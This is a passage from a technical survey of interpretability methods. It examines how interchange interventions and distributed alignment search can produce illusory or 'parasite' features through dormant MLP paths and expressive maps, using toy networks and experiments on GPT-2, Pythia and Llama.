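An MLP expands the residual stream into a longer vector of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that brings it back to the original size. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden values and 768 outputs. The null space of the output matrix therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, and changes within it cannot affect the rest of the model.

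Makelov and colleagues expect to find an illusory direction in almost any MLP that lies between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one that reads it. The feature can bypass the MLP through the residual stream, and neither ingredient of the illusory direction requires the MLP to contribute to the task. The ignored difference is available because the MLP takes the residual stream as input, so its hidden values vary with the feature. In every layer of GPT-2 Small except the first, the relevant geometry roughly survived both the nonlinear function and the projection onto the output matrix's null space. The push is available because the output matrix has full rank, so every direction in the residual stream can be produced by some hidden direction.

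To test whether a swap depends on a difference the model normally ignores, a researcher can split d into the part in the null space and the part orthogonal to it, then swap along the orthogonal part alone. If the effect survives, the swap did not need the null-space part. If the effect mostly disappears, the orthogonal part was close to dormant. A researcher can also check which of the two parts separates the inputs.

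### Names in GPT-2 Small

The main experiment uses sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with *Mary*. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Counting layers from 0, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

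Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal. In their test pairs, the source sentence has the names in the opposite order from the base sentence: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The answer is still *Mary*, but Mary is now the second name. If a swap transfers only the position, the modified run should copy the second name in the base sentence, *John*, which neither unmodified run gives as its answer. The total effect T can't serve as the unit here, because replacing the whole input would leave the answer at *Mary*. They instead measured the percentage by which a swap reduces the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

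They trained one DAS direction in the hidden values of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The training objective was the logit difference, which has no upper limit. The names, objects, places and sentence template used in testing did not appear in training. For each site, the table gives the reduction in the logit difference and, in brackets, how often the model's top prediction became the wrong name.

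| What is swapped | MLP hidden values | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

On these test sentences the logit difference averages about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for *Mary*. A reduction of 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, so the right name is still more likely. A reduction of 140.7% changes the odds to about 4 to 1 for *John*.

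The MLP results fit the dormant-path account. Patching all the hidden values made the model slightly more confident in the right name, and removing the null-space part of the learned direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the algebra predicts. The null-space part also separated the two name orders much better than the other part did. The fit is imperfect because, with a strictly dormant part, the remaining effect would have been zero instead of 13.5%.

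To check that the MLP's own computation was not responsible, they ran a copy with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the usual length. They trained a DAS direction on the copy's hidden values, swapped along it, and added only the resulting change in the copy's output to the real MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference more than the original direction had. A random MLP can't have learned anything about repeated names, so DAS can evidently find a working direction at this point in the network whatever the MLP computes. The pattern also held when they swapped 100 dimensions instead of one.

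### The residual stream as a safer site

The residual-stream direction passed the same test, but the null space had to be defined differently because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 affects some later component. Makelov and colleagues considered only the three heads that use the position signal. Their query matrices, which determine what each head looks for, respond to 192 of the 768 dimensions, and the other 576 served as the null space. The learned direction had 91% of its length within the 192 dimensions, compared with an expected 50% for a random direction.

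They also computed a direction without DAS by taking the gradient of the three heads' preference for one name over the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions, and swapping along it reduced the logit difference by 111.5%. They then looked for the components that write to the DAS direction. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the four that Wang and colleagues had identified made contributions that depended on the name order. This last check is especially useful because it uses ordinary runs, without a swap.

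They argue more generally that the residual stream is a bottleneck, because everything that earlier layers have computed at a token has to pass through it at that token. The real signal can go around an MLP while the swap opens a second path through it, but the signal can't go around the residual stream, at least at the same token. They recommend running DAS at such bottlenecks and checking any direction by means other than its effect on the output.

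*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first part of this advice and adds another safeguard. Its method chooses subspaces without using the effects of swapping them, and makes them as statistically independent of one another as possible. In the toy network, the projections onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always equal, so a criterion based on independence would not favor splitting the first two hidden values that way.

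But the bottleneck covers only one token. After layer 8, attention can still bring information to the last token from elsewhere in the sentence, and by the time of a swap at an earlier token, it may already have moved the information to another token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found sites where DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had none, and all of them are in the residual stream. The effect can also occur without a strict null space, as long as the inputs differ mostly along directions that later layers barely use. Even the well-supported name-position direction has a larger effect than the whole state, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

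An intervention can also activate an unused path without a trained direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small network with three units, each active only when its input is positive. The network outputs class A if any unit is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state changes the answer to A, but only because it activates the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input of either class.

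### Facts and rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. For example, they trained a direction in an MLP's hidden values to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with *Rome*, using a run on "The Colosseum is in" as the source. The swaps often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's null-space part or patched all the hidden values.

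Such a swap is closely related to ROME, a model-editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix abᵀ to an MLP's output matrix W. For a vector of hidden values x, this edit adds (b · x)a to the MLP's output. A swap along d adds (d · (x_s − x))Wd, where x_s comes from the source run. Both add a fixed vector, scaled by a dot product that depends on x. For any single swap, some rank-one edit changes the MLP's output at that token by the same amount.

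Adding (4, 0, 0) to the toy network's output weights gives (4, 2, 1), and the network then outputs 5 when the input is 1. The edit works through the first hidden value, which the original network did not use. It also changes the output for every other input, since the network now multiplies by 5.

Conversely, the researchers approximated ROME edits with a one-dimensional intervention, a form of deletion in which d need not have length one. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention was very similar to the edits. Without its null-space part, it scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model assigns the new fact a probability of 1. This may explain why ROME can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. An edit is meant to change the model, so using a dormant path is not a defect, but a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored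 in that layer.

### The reply from the researchers behind DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) first applies Makelov et al.'s null-space test to (0, 0, 1), the direction in the toy network that Makelov et al. consider faithful. The null space of the output weights is the plane at right angles to (0, 2, 1), and removing it from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is gone and the direction counts as an illusion under the test.

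The result depends on a detail. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining part to length one, and they write that this would make the loss even larger. In fact it removes the loss. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, which gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. But their objection survives in another form, because the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network whether one rescales or not:

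| Direction | Output after the full swap | Null-space part removed, not rescaled | Null-space part removed, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), "faithful" | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, "illusory" | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, the line of all natural states | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. The direction in the last row keeps the least, although swapping along it is the same as patching the whole state. With rescaling, every direction passes unless it lies entirely in the null space, because removing the null space leaves only one dimension here. In GPT-2, removing the null space of the MLP's output matrix leaves 768 dimensions, so a direction can fail the rescaled test, and the MLP direction did.

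Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a direction following a network's natural variation will usually have a null-space part. In the toy network, all natural states lie on the line through (1, 0, 1), which is not at right angles to the null space of the output weights. There is no reason to expect a right angle, because a particular later component will ignore some of the variation that earlier layers produce. Wu and colleagues agree that the pattern in MLPs will be common, but regard it as an ordinary fact about the geometry of representations. They would take any clear cases established in real models as evidence of "latent causal structure".

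They are right that a null-space part is not suspicious in itself, as the last row of the table shows. It becomes suspicious if the swap uses the difference in the null space to push the state somewhere that natural inputs don't. Most one-dimensional swaps do not stay within the natural variation, contrary to the reply's claim that interchange interventions do so by construction. The toy network can reach neither (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), so by this standard the faithful direction is no better than the illusory one.

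### Half the logit difference, 4% of the answers

The reply also disputes that the GPT-2 experiment found anything in the MLP. Wu and colleagues judge a direction by IIA, and the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly about 91% of the time. In their own work they often see far higher values, such as 85% for a reasoning task in a larger model. They consider 4.2% a failure to find relevant structure, which would mean that DAS gave the correct result for this MLP.

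They also criticise the percentage reduction in the logit difference. If the model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50% although the probability has barely changed. The criticism is fair, but the example doesn't match the experiment, in which the starting odds were typically 27 to 1.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the low accuracy. Four heads write the position signal and three are its main readers, so changing one component will rarely change the answer, and a shift of nearly half the logit difference is large for a single MLP. An experiment in Wu and colleagues' reply supports this argument. They trained a separate direction for each attention head in layer 8, and every head had an IIA of about 0%. Yet heads 6 and 10 in that layer are known to write the signal, and leaving either out of a combined swap caused the largest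 drops. A low IIA at a single component is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

The MLP direction could have misled a researcher who reported log odds, as *CausalGym* (Arora et al.) does, into listing the MLP as a place where the model handles name position. A researcher who reported only IIA would have dismissed the direction.

The objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues expect that many directions could do this without revealing anything about how the model recalls facts. They would require training on many examples and testing on others, as in the experiment on names. The results on facts still support the point about editing, since a ROME edit also targets one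 fact at a time, but they provide little evidence about what DAS would find with proper training.

### Rotating the network exchanges the roles

Makelov and colleagues themselves supply perhaps the best argument against calling the toy direction illusory. Describe the hidden state by its projections onto three other directions at right angles to one another, the first of which is the illusory one:

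| New axis | Input weight | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | carries the input to the output |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22 | 0 | varies, but has no effect |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

The network computes the same function as before, because 0.71x × 1.41 is x. But now the illusory direction carries the signal, and the previously faithful direction, (0, 0, 1), is a mixture of the ignored axis and the dormant one. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

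Wu and colleagues make a related point with a different rotation, in which the network computes x − x + x. Changing either positive term to x′ makes the output x′. They conclude that the network has two equally good descriptions, and that we should expect a method based on swaps to find both.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network and say they use it only for illustration. In a transformer, they argue, the equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden values with the residual stream that bypasses it. Attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work, so mixing them would make the explanation more complicated and less principled. This defence is reasonable for directions inside an MLP, but it doesn't help in choosing between two directions in the residual stream at the same site, where any rotation stays within a single component.

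### Which disagreements can experiments settle?

There is little dispute about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, compared with 74.8% and 4.2% in the original. They also found that the position signal arrives mainly through attention in layer 8.

In 2024, it was still an open question whether swapping a trained direction often has substantial effects that swapping the whole state does not. Tanyel and Ayvaz later answered much of this question with their maps, at least for small models.

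The MLP might also contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but they find it implausible because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and because a random MLP gives the same result. One could test for it by looking for natural inputs on which the signals don't cancel, which would show that the model sometimes uses the path. Tanyel and Ayvaz list a version of this as an open problem, asking whether an input can open the paths they found without an intervention.

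No experiment will settle what should count as a feature. Wu and colleagues consider a hypothesis with an IIA of 100% a faithful account of how the network behaves under the interventions tested. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) likewise describes DAS as treating a low-loss mapping as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. By this standard, (1, 1, 0)/√2 represents the input of the toy network as well as (0, 0, 1) does. Makelov and colleagues want a feature to be something the model uses when nobody intervenes, but they concede that they have no precise definition of a true explanation to measure against. They also assume that the boundaries between heads, MLPs and the residual stream are meaningful, an assumption the first standard does not need.

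Grant and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the reply, take a position between the two. Moving along a dormant direction takes the model outside its natural states by definition, but whether this is a problem depends on the claim. The MLP direction in GPT-2 is good evidence that intervening at that site can influence the choice of name, but poor evidence that the model stores the name's position there, which is the claim researchers usually want to make.

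Avoiding null spaces would not remove the difficulty. Sutter and colleagues treat the dormant path as a special case of a wider problem. In the wider problem, the direction that separates the inputs may be used elsewhere in the model, and the direction that steers the output may also vary on ordinary inputs.

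## Can one direction join two features that the model keeps apart?

A swap can link two directions that the model constantly uses for different purposes. The combination then behaves like a feature the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

### A verb that appears to follow gender

Their main example is a rule that English doesn't have, in which the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would continue with *is* and "The woman next to the counter" with *are*. A competent model predicts *is* after both, so it should have no variable that depends on the subject's gender and determines the verb's number.

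But the model does need gender to choose between *he* and *she*, and number to choose between *is* and *are*. Suppose, with made-up values, that the state has one coordinate for gender and one for number. The first is −1 for men and 1 for women. The second is −0.8 for both subjects, since both are singular, and the model predicts *are* when the second coordinate is above zero. Swapping along d = (0.71, 0.71) from the woman's sentence into the man's adds (1, 1) to (−1, −0.8). This gives (0, 0.2), so the verb changes to *are*. The opposite swap gives (0, −1.8), so the verb stays *is*. Someone who looked only at these outputs would conclude that d holds the invented feature.

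Sutter and colleagues distinguish discriminative directions from steering directions. A discriminative direction separates the inputs, so that every state of one class projects above some positive threshold and every state of the other class projects below the matching negative threshold. A steering direction controls the output, so that the model gives one kind of answer when the projection is above a positive threshold and the other kind when it is below the matching negative threshold. In a real feature, the same variable separates the inputs and controls the output. A parasite feature uses the difference along a discriminative direction to move the state along a steering direction, although the model does not connect the two.

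They concede that "does not connect" is hard to define for a deep network, but offer two conditions that they think should generally be enough. The two concepts should be unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are, and moving along the discriminative direction should not shift the point at which the output changes. Some pairs of directions might meet neither condition and still be independent, so the conditions identify clear cases without fully defining the term.

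Unlike the steering direction in a dormant path, the number direction varies with whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model may use the gender direction to choose pronouns. The two directions also represent different concepts, whereas the GPT-2 example involved only the position of a name. A test that looks for null spaces or inactive directions could therefore miss a parasite feature.

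### How far an ordinary swap can push

The example worked because the singular subjects were close to the point where the verb changes. If their number coordinate were −3 instead of −0.8, the same swap would move it only to −2, and the verb would stay *is*.

No other direction in the plane would do better. Let p be the discriminative direction and s a steering direction at right angles to it, and suppose that the runs differ along p but agree along s. As with a dormant path, an ordinary swap along a mixture d of the two can produce a push along s at most half as large as this difference. Turning d towards s puts a larger share of the resulting change along s, but the swap then picks up less of the difference between the runs. A direction outside the plane could pick up other differences between the runs, but the push along s still cannot exceed half the length of the whole difference between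 the two states.

### Reading along one vector and writing along another

The experiments in Sutter and colleagues mostly rely on a richer map, which they call rotation+linear. It first rotates the state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates and leaves the rest alone. The researcher swaps the first of the two new coordinates and undoes both steps. Only one number passes from the source run to the base run, as in an ordinary swap, but the new state is now

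h_b + w (r · (h_s − h_b)), with r · w = 1

The swap measures the difference between the two runs along r and adds that multiple of w. If Φ is the matrix of the whole map, r is its first row and w is the first column of its inverse, so their dot product is 1. The new state therefore has the source's value along r. The ordinary swap is the special case r = w = d.

Let r = (1, 0.1) and w = (0, 10), so that r · w = 1. With singular at −3, the man's state is (−1, −3) and the woman's is (1, −3). Their values along r are −1.3 and 0.7, a difference of 2, so the swap adds 2w = (0, 20) and the man's state becomes (−1, 17). Its value along r is now −1 + 1.7 = 0.7, as required. The swap leaves the gender coordinate unchanged and moves the number coordinate by 20, compared with at most 1 for an ordinary swap. This shift has no upper limit. For example, r = (1, 0.01) and w = (0, 100) would give a shift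 of 200.

Separate vectors also have a legitimate use, because they can keep a difference in one feature from changing another. In the earlier example, the features f₁ = (1, 0) for "plural" and f₂ = (0.5, 0.87) for "animate" are 60 degrees apart. With r = (1, −0.58) and w = (1, 0), a source run with one more unit of f₂ changes the value along r by 0.5 − 0.58 × 0.87, which is zero up to rounding, so the swap does nothing. A source run with one more unit of f₁ changes the value by 1, so the swap adds exactly f₁. No single direction d could both ignore f₂ and add exactly f₁. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) had already replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible symmetric matrix to understand how some recurrent networks solved their task.

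In the legitimate case, w is the change that the feature makes in ordinary runs, so two inputs that differ only in f₁ have states that differ by w. In the spurious case, the man's and woman's states don't differ along w. The formula allows both cases, and the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. A large product of the lengths of r and w is a possible warning sign. The product is 1 for an ordinary swap, 1.15 for the legitimate example and 10.05 for the spurious one, but cleanly separating two real features only 6 degrees apart would also take a product of about 10.

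For a swap of one coordinate, the map is considerably more expressive than a rotation, though Sutter and colleagues present it as only marginally so. Any r and w lie in a common plane, so a linear map of two well-chosen coordinates can produce every pair with r · w = 1, the same pairs an unrestricted invertible linear map can produce. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this swap has 8,190 free numbers, compared with 4,095 for an ordinary swap.

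### When the spurious link always works

The main theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which some invertible linear map makes a spurious feature pass the interchange test on every pair of inputs. There must be a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are not parallel. The inputs within each class must also lie close together along the discriminative direction, relative to how far the states are from the points where the output changes.

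To see why this is enough, let k be the push along s per unit of difference along p. Suppose values along p are below −1 in one class and above 1 in the other, and differ by at most 0.2 within each class. Suppose also that all states lie between −3 and −2 along s, and that the output is settled when the value along s is below −1 or above 1.

- A swap between classes must take even the furthest state, at −3, past 1. The push has to exceed 4, and the classes are at least 2 apart, so k must be greater than 2.
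- A swap within a class must not change the output by accident. A state at −2 is 1 away from the threshold at −1, and the difference read is at most 0.2, so k must be less than 5.

Any k between 2 and 5 works. With k = 3, the proof uses r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3), and the swap takes the man's state from (−1, −3) to (1, 3). If plural subjects are at 3, this is the state for "The women", which the model reaches in ordinary use but never from these inputs, so a check for unnatural states would not flag it.

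The theorem assumes that the unmodified model already gives the algorithm's answers. This is false for the gender rule when both subjects are women, because the rule requires *are* but the model predicts *is*. The model still predicts *is* after the swap.

A second theorem covers ordinary swaps, which cannot choose k freely. In this example, it would require each class to lie more than 4 from zero along p instead of 1, and it would also limit how much the states vary within a class. The published proof uses the difference of the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way under the paper's own definitions, but their sum works. These conditions are stricter than those for the richer map, but they can be met, because half of a large difference can be enough when the output is easy to change.

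### Gender and number in trained models

Sutter and colleagues trained both kinds of swap on the gender rule in Pythia-1b, at the last token of the subject, using 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing. When the two subjects had the same gender, the training target was no change, which avoids the problem of the two women. The richer swap strongly affected the verb across layers, with the best result in layer 4. Ordinary one-dimensional swaps also had some effect but did not control the verb consistently.

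They repeated the experiment in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the richer swap had the larger effect in 26 of the 28 layers. Its log odds effect in its best layer was 2.83, which multiplies the odds of the intended verb form by about 17. The ordinary swap reached 2.03, a factor of about 8. In GPT2-medium, the ordinary swap had the larger effect in 20 of the 24 layers and did slightly better in its best layer, with 2.53 against 2.46. The richer swap includes every ordinary swap as a special case, so its lower scores must come from training that failed to find the best solution.

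The GPT2-medium result matters most for studies that use plain DAS. Swapping a single direction multiplied the odds by about 13 under a rule we would not expect the model to follow. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether ordinary swaps found a parasite feature there, but it is hard to think of a faithful feature that would explain the result. The control task of Arora and colleagues, in which DAS made models produce *dog* or *give*, looks similar in hindsight, since it joined a real grammatical difference to unrelated outputs.

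Another test used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is" in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained a richer swap to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Taking the value from a sentence about breakfast should then make the model call the concert review negative, although both sentences are positive. On nouns and adjectives not seen in training, the swap multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37 on average. Success on new words therefore doesn't rule out that the swap joined two separate features, because the topic still separates the new sentences and the steering direction still works on them. When both sentences had the same topic, the swap should have changed nothing, but it shifted the log odds by about 1.5.

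### The carry in two-digit addition

A parasite feature does little harm in the case of the gender rule, because nobody would propose that rule as an account of a language model. The carry in addition is a more serious case because it is a plausible variable that researchers have looked for. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so a 1 carries into the tens column. If the model computes this carry separately, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

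Mueller and colleagues included the carry in their benchmark. Swapping sixteen dimensions with DAS reached an IIA of at most 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. On pairs chosen to differ in the carry, DAS had seemed to find it at the last token in the middle layers. But in these pairs the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, and the swap failed completely on random pairs. They concluded that the models may not represent the carry at all, or may represent it non-linearly. Llama-3.1 reads a multi-digit number as a single token, so its input doesn't force it to add column by column.

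Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of a public competition on the same benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. A variant of DAS with a non-linear function in its training raised the scores for city attributes, but its best score for the carry was still 65%. Arad and colleagues also warn that an expressive map might itself learn a variable instead of finding it in the model.

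Sutter and colleagues then used their richer map to look for the carry, again at the last token. Swapping a single number in layer 20 gave the predicted sum on at least 96.6% of test pairs, while ordinary one-dimensional swaps did much worse. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the richer map had found a carry that earlier methods missed.

To check, they kept the same inputs but changed what the swap was supposed to do. Moving a carry in or out now had to change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No carry in arithmetic adds 3, for example, yet the swap again succeeded on at least 96.6% of pairs for every number they tried. Passing the original test was therefore very weak evidence for the carry. The new result doesn't refute the carry, though, since a swap along a real one would also have passed the original test.

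The result also gives ten incompatible algorithms that fit the same layer of the same model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found something similar in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute the exclusive "or" of two inputs, more than one algorithm had an IIA of 1, and each fitted several different sets of neurons. Parasite features are one possible cause of such multiple fits, but they are also a separate problem, because an alignment could be parasitic even if it were the only one that passed the test.

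### Charting the plane

The richer map works within a plane, so the researchers could chart the effect of every position in it. They moved the state of a randomly chosen test prompt to each point on a grid and recorded how the output changed. For addition, the change was the new answer minus the old one. For the gender rule, it was the rise in the plural verb's log probability plus the fall in the singular verb's.

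In the carry chart, prompts with and without a carry form two clusters along one diagonal. Both clusters lie in a middle zone where the answer stays the same. Along the perpendicular diagonal, the answer goes up by 10 on one side of this zone and down by 10 on the other. The swap takes its value from the first diagonal and moves the state along the second. The chart for the gender rule has the same structure.

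For comparison, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, and it had an effect of 4.3 in its best layer. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the zone that produces the matching verb form. The same line could therefore separate the inputs and steer the output, as it should for a real feature.

In the parasitic charts, the line between the clusters runs parallel to the borders between the output zones, so moving from one cluster to the other doesn't change the output. This is better evidence than the right angle, because parallel lines stay parallel under any invertible linear map, while the learned map stretches the plane, which changes angles.

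The researchers also deleted the whole plane from the state in layer 20. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten trials that deleted random planes at the same layer, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a reported variation of 0.13 points. The learned plane may matter slightly more than a random one, but deleting it caused only about three more errors per thousand problems. A model that relied on this plane for its carries should do much worse. Sutter and colleagues add that models can compensate for deleted components, so a small loss is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane, but not proof. The gender rule has no equivalent test because the model doesn't follow that rule.

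### Carries in other forms

The charts and the deletion concern one plane in one layer, and the model might use a carry earlier. Feucht and colleagues found that the layer-18 MLP of the same model combines the two quantities in questions about days and months. If the model also combines the numbers at that layer in plain addition, it would already have used a carry by layer 20. Any trace of the carry left there would still separate the inputs but would no longer affect the answer.

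Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in another model, Olmo-3-7B, using versions that write out their reasoning. Probes recovered the carries from the internal states, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the answers as a different carry would. A version of DAS produced the complete predicted answer on 1 of 64 test pairs in an early post-training checkpoint and 8 of 64 in the final one. Patching all the activations of eight tokens in layer 27 never produced it. The tests were demanding because one digit had to change while all the others stayed the same. These failures fit the limit on ordinary swaps, though Dalton notes that the choice of site or the training could also explain them.

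The model may also keep a graded carry rather than a yes-or-no one. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its states in the last layer. The states varied smoothly with the total contributed by the columns to the right. At the tens column, that total is 0.9 in 25 + 64 and 1.1 in 27 + 64. Rounding down gives the usual carries, 0 and 1. The model's errors were concentrated where the total was close to a whole number, as expected if it rounded down a slightly noisy estimate. A swap trained only to distinguish carry from no carry would treat 0.1 and 0.9 as the same value. Most of this evidence comes from probes and the arrangement of the states, so it supports a graded carry but doesn't show that later computation depends on it.

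## What is gained and lost by swapping more dimensions?

When a one-dimensional swap fails to isolate a variable, as it did for the carry, the obvious next step is to exchange more of the state. Let P be a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The rank-k swap replaces the base state by

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

With k = 1, the formula is the one-dimensional swap. When k equals D, the number of dimensions in the state, PPᵀ is the identity matrix, so the formula gives h_s, which is whole-state patching.

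In the earlier example, h_b is (1, 2, 3), h_s is (4, 1, −2) and d is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding (−0.8, 0.6, 0) as a second column changes the swapped state from (1.6, 2.8, 3) to (4, 1, 3), which has the source's first two coordinates and the base's third. The columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would give the same result because they span the same plane. A successful rank-two swap therefore identifies a plane, but not two separate features within it.

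### One subspace for many pairs

For a single pair of inputs, swapping more than one dimension gains nothing. The rank-two swap above moves the base state by (3, −1, 0), and a one-dimensional swap along the direction of that movement, (0.95, −0.32, 0), produces the same state. This works for any P because the movement is always at right angles to the part of the difference that the swap leaves out. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, the new state always lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the base state to the source state. A one-dimensional swap can reach any point on that sphere if its direction is chosen to suit.

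Extra dimensions help because the same subspace has to work for many pairs. The changes between three values that are all the same distance apart point in different directions, so no single d fits them all, but a plane does. In general, k dimensions can capture the differences among any k + 1 values exactly. Six dimensions are therefore enough for the seven days of the week in any arrangement, and two are enough if the days lie on a circle.

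Swapping more dimensions preserves less of the base run. A rank-k swap preserves the base state's values along D − k mutually orthogonal directions. A random subspace of k dimensions contains, on average, a share k/D of the squared distance between the two states. In a state with 4,096 dimensions, swapping a random direction therefore moves the base state about 1.6% as far as whole-state patching would. Swapping a random subspace of 512 dimensions moves it about 35% as far, and swapping one of 2,048 dimensions moves it about 71% as far. A swap of that size transfers a lot of unrelated information even before training.

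A larger subspace doesn't separate overlapping features either. If the directions for "plural" and "animate" are 60 degrees apart, swapping a plane that contains both transfers both features in full. Transferring all of "plural" and none of "animate" would require a subspace that contains the "plural" direction and is at right angles to the "animate" direction, which is impossible because the two directions aren't at right angles to each other.

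### How the largest possible effect grows with rank

The matrix M, which combines the differences between runs with the gradients of the output, also limits the effect of larger swaps. To first order, the mean effect of a rank-k swap is the trace of PᵀMP. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this trace lies between the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues of M and the sum of the k largest.

If the earlier two-coordinate example had a third coordinate that neither varied nor affected the output, the eigenvalues of M would be 1.207, 0 and −0.207. The largest possible effect would be 1.207 at ranks one and two, and 1 at rank three, where the swap covers the whole state.

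The same happens whenever all pairs share one output direction. M then has at most one positive eigenvalue, so swapping more directions cannot increase the effect. In tasks with two possible answers, the median effect of DAS per model at ranks 2 to 64 was 0.97 to 1.01 times its effect at rank one. When Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped everything except one learned direction, the effect still exceeded the total effect T in 1,129 of the 1,149 cases where this was possible. Leaving out a single direction with a negative effect is enough to exceed T, so the excess doesn't fade as a swap approaches the whole state.

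Swapping more dimensions raises the limit when different pairs need different output directions. In the earlier example where M is half the identity matrix, swapping one direction can produce at most half the mean whole-state effect, while swapping two produces all of it.

The task with twenty possible names is an example of this. Its test pairs contained 43 or 44 different contrasts between names, and a direction that turns *Mary* into *John* need not turn *Jessica* into *Andrew*. At rank one, DAS stayed far below T, and even the best single direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz found fell short of T in every model. At rank 16, DAS exceeded T in all 27 combinations of model and task, with effects between 1.13 and 1.60 T, and it also exceeded T in all 27 at rank 64.

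A researcher who stopped at rank one would conclude that the site holds little of the information about names. At rank 16, the same training objective overshoots T. Some intermediate rank would probably give an effect close to T, but that would not show that the model uses that many dimensions, because the effect also depends on how strongly the objective rewards overshooting.

Having more than two answers doesn't guarantee such growth. In 21 other tasks per model, the limit calculated from the test pairs rose by a median of 0.36 to 1.74 T between ranks 1 and 16, depending on the model, but the effect of DAS on those pairs changed by no more than 0.02 T. Subspaces built from the eigenvectors of the training pairs also gained almost nothing, so most of the increase in the limit was specific to the pairs used to calculate it.

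### A larger subspace can still use a dormant path

Makelov and colleagues found the same dormant-path pattern when they swapped 100 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's MLP instead of one. Their toy network shows why extra dimensions need not help. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), its output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the predicted output through a hidden value that is normally always zero. Adding a second direction to the swap from 5 into 1 has different effects depending on which one it is:

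| Second direction | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, −1)/√3 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (3, 2, 5) | 9 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

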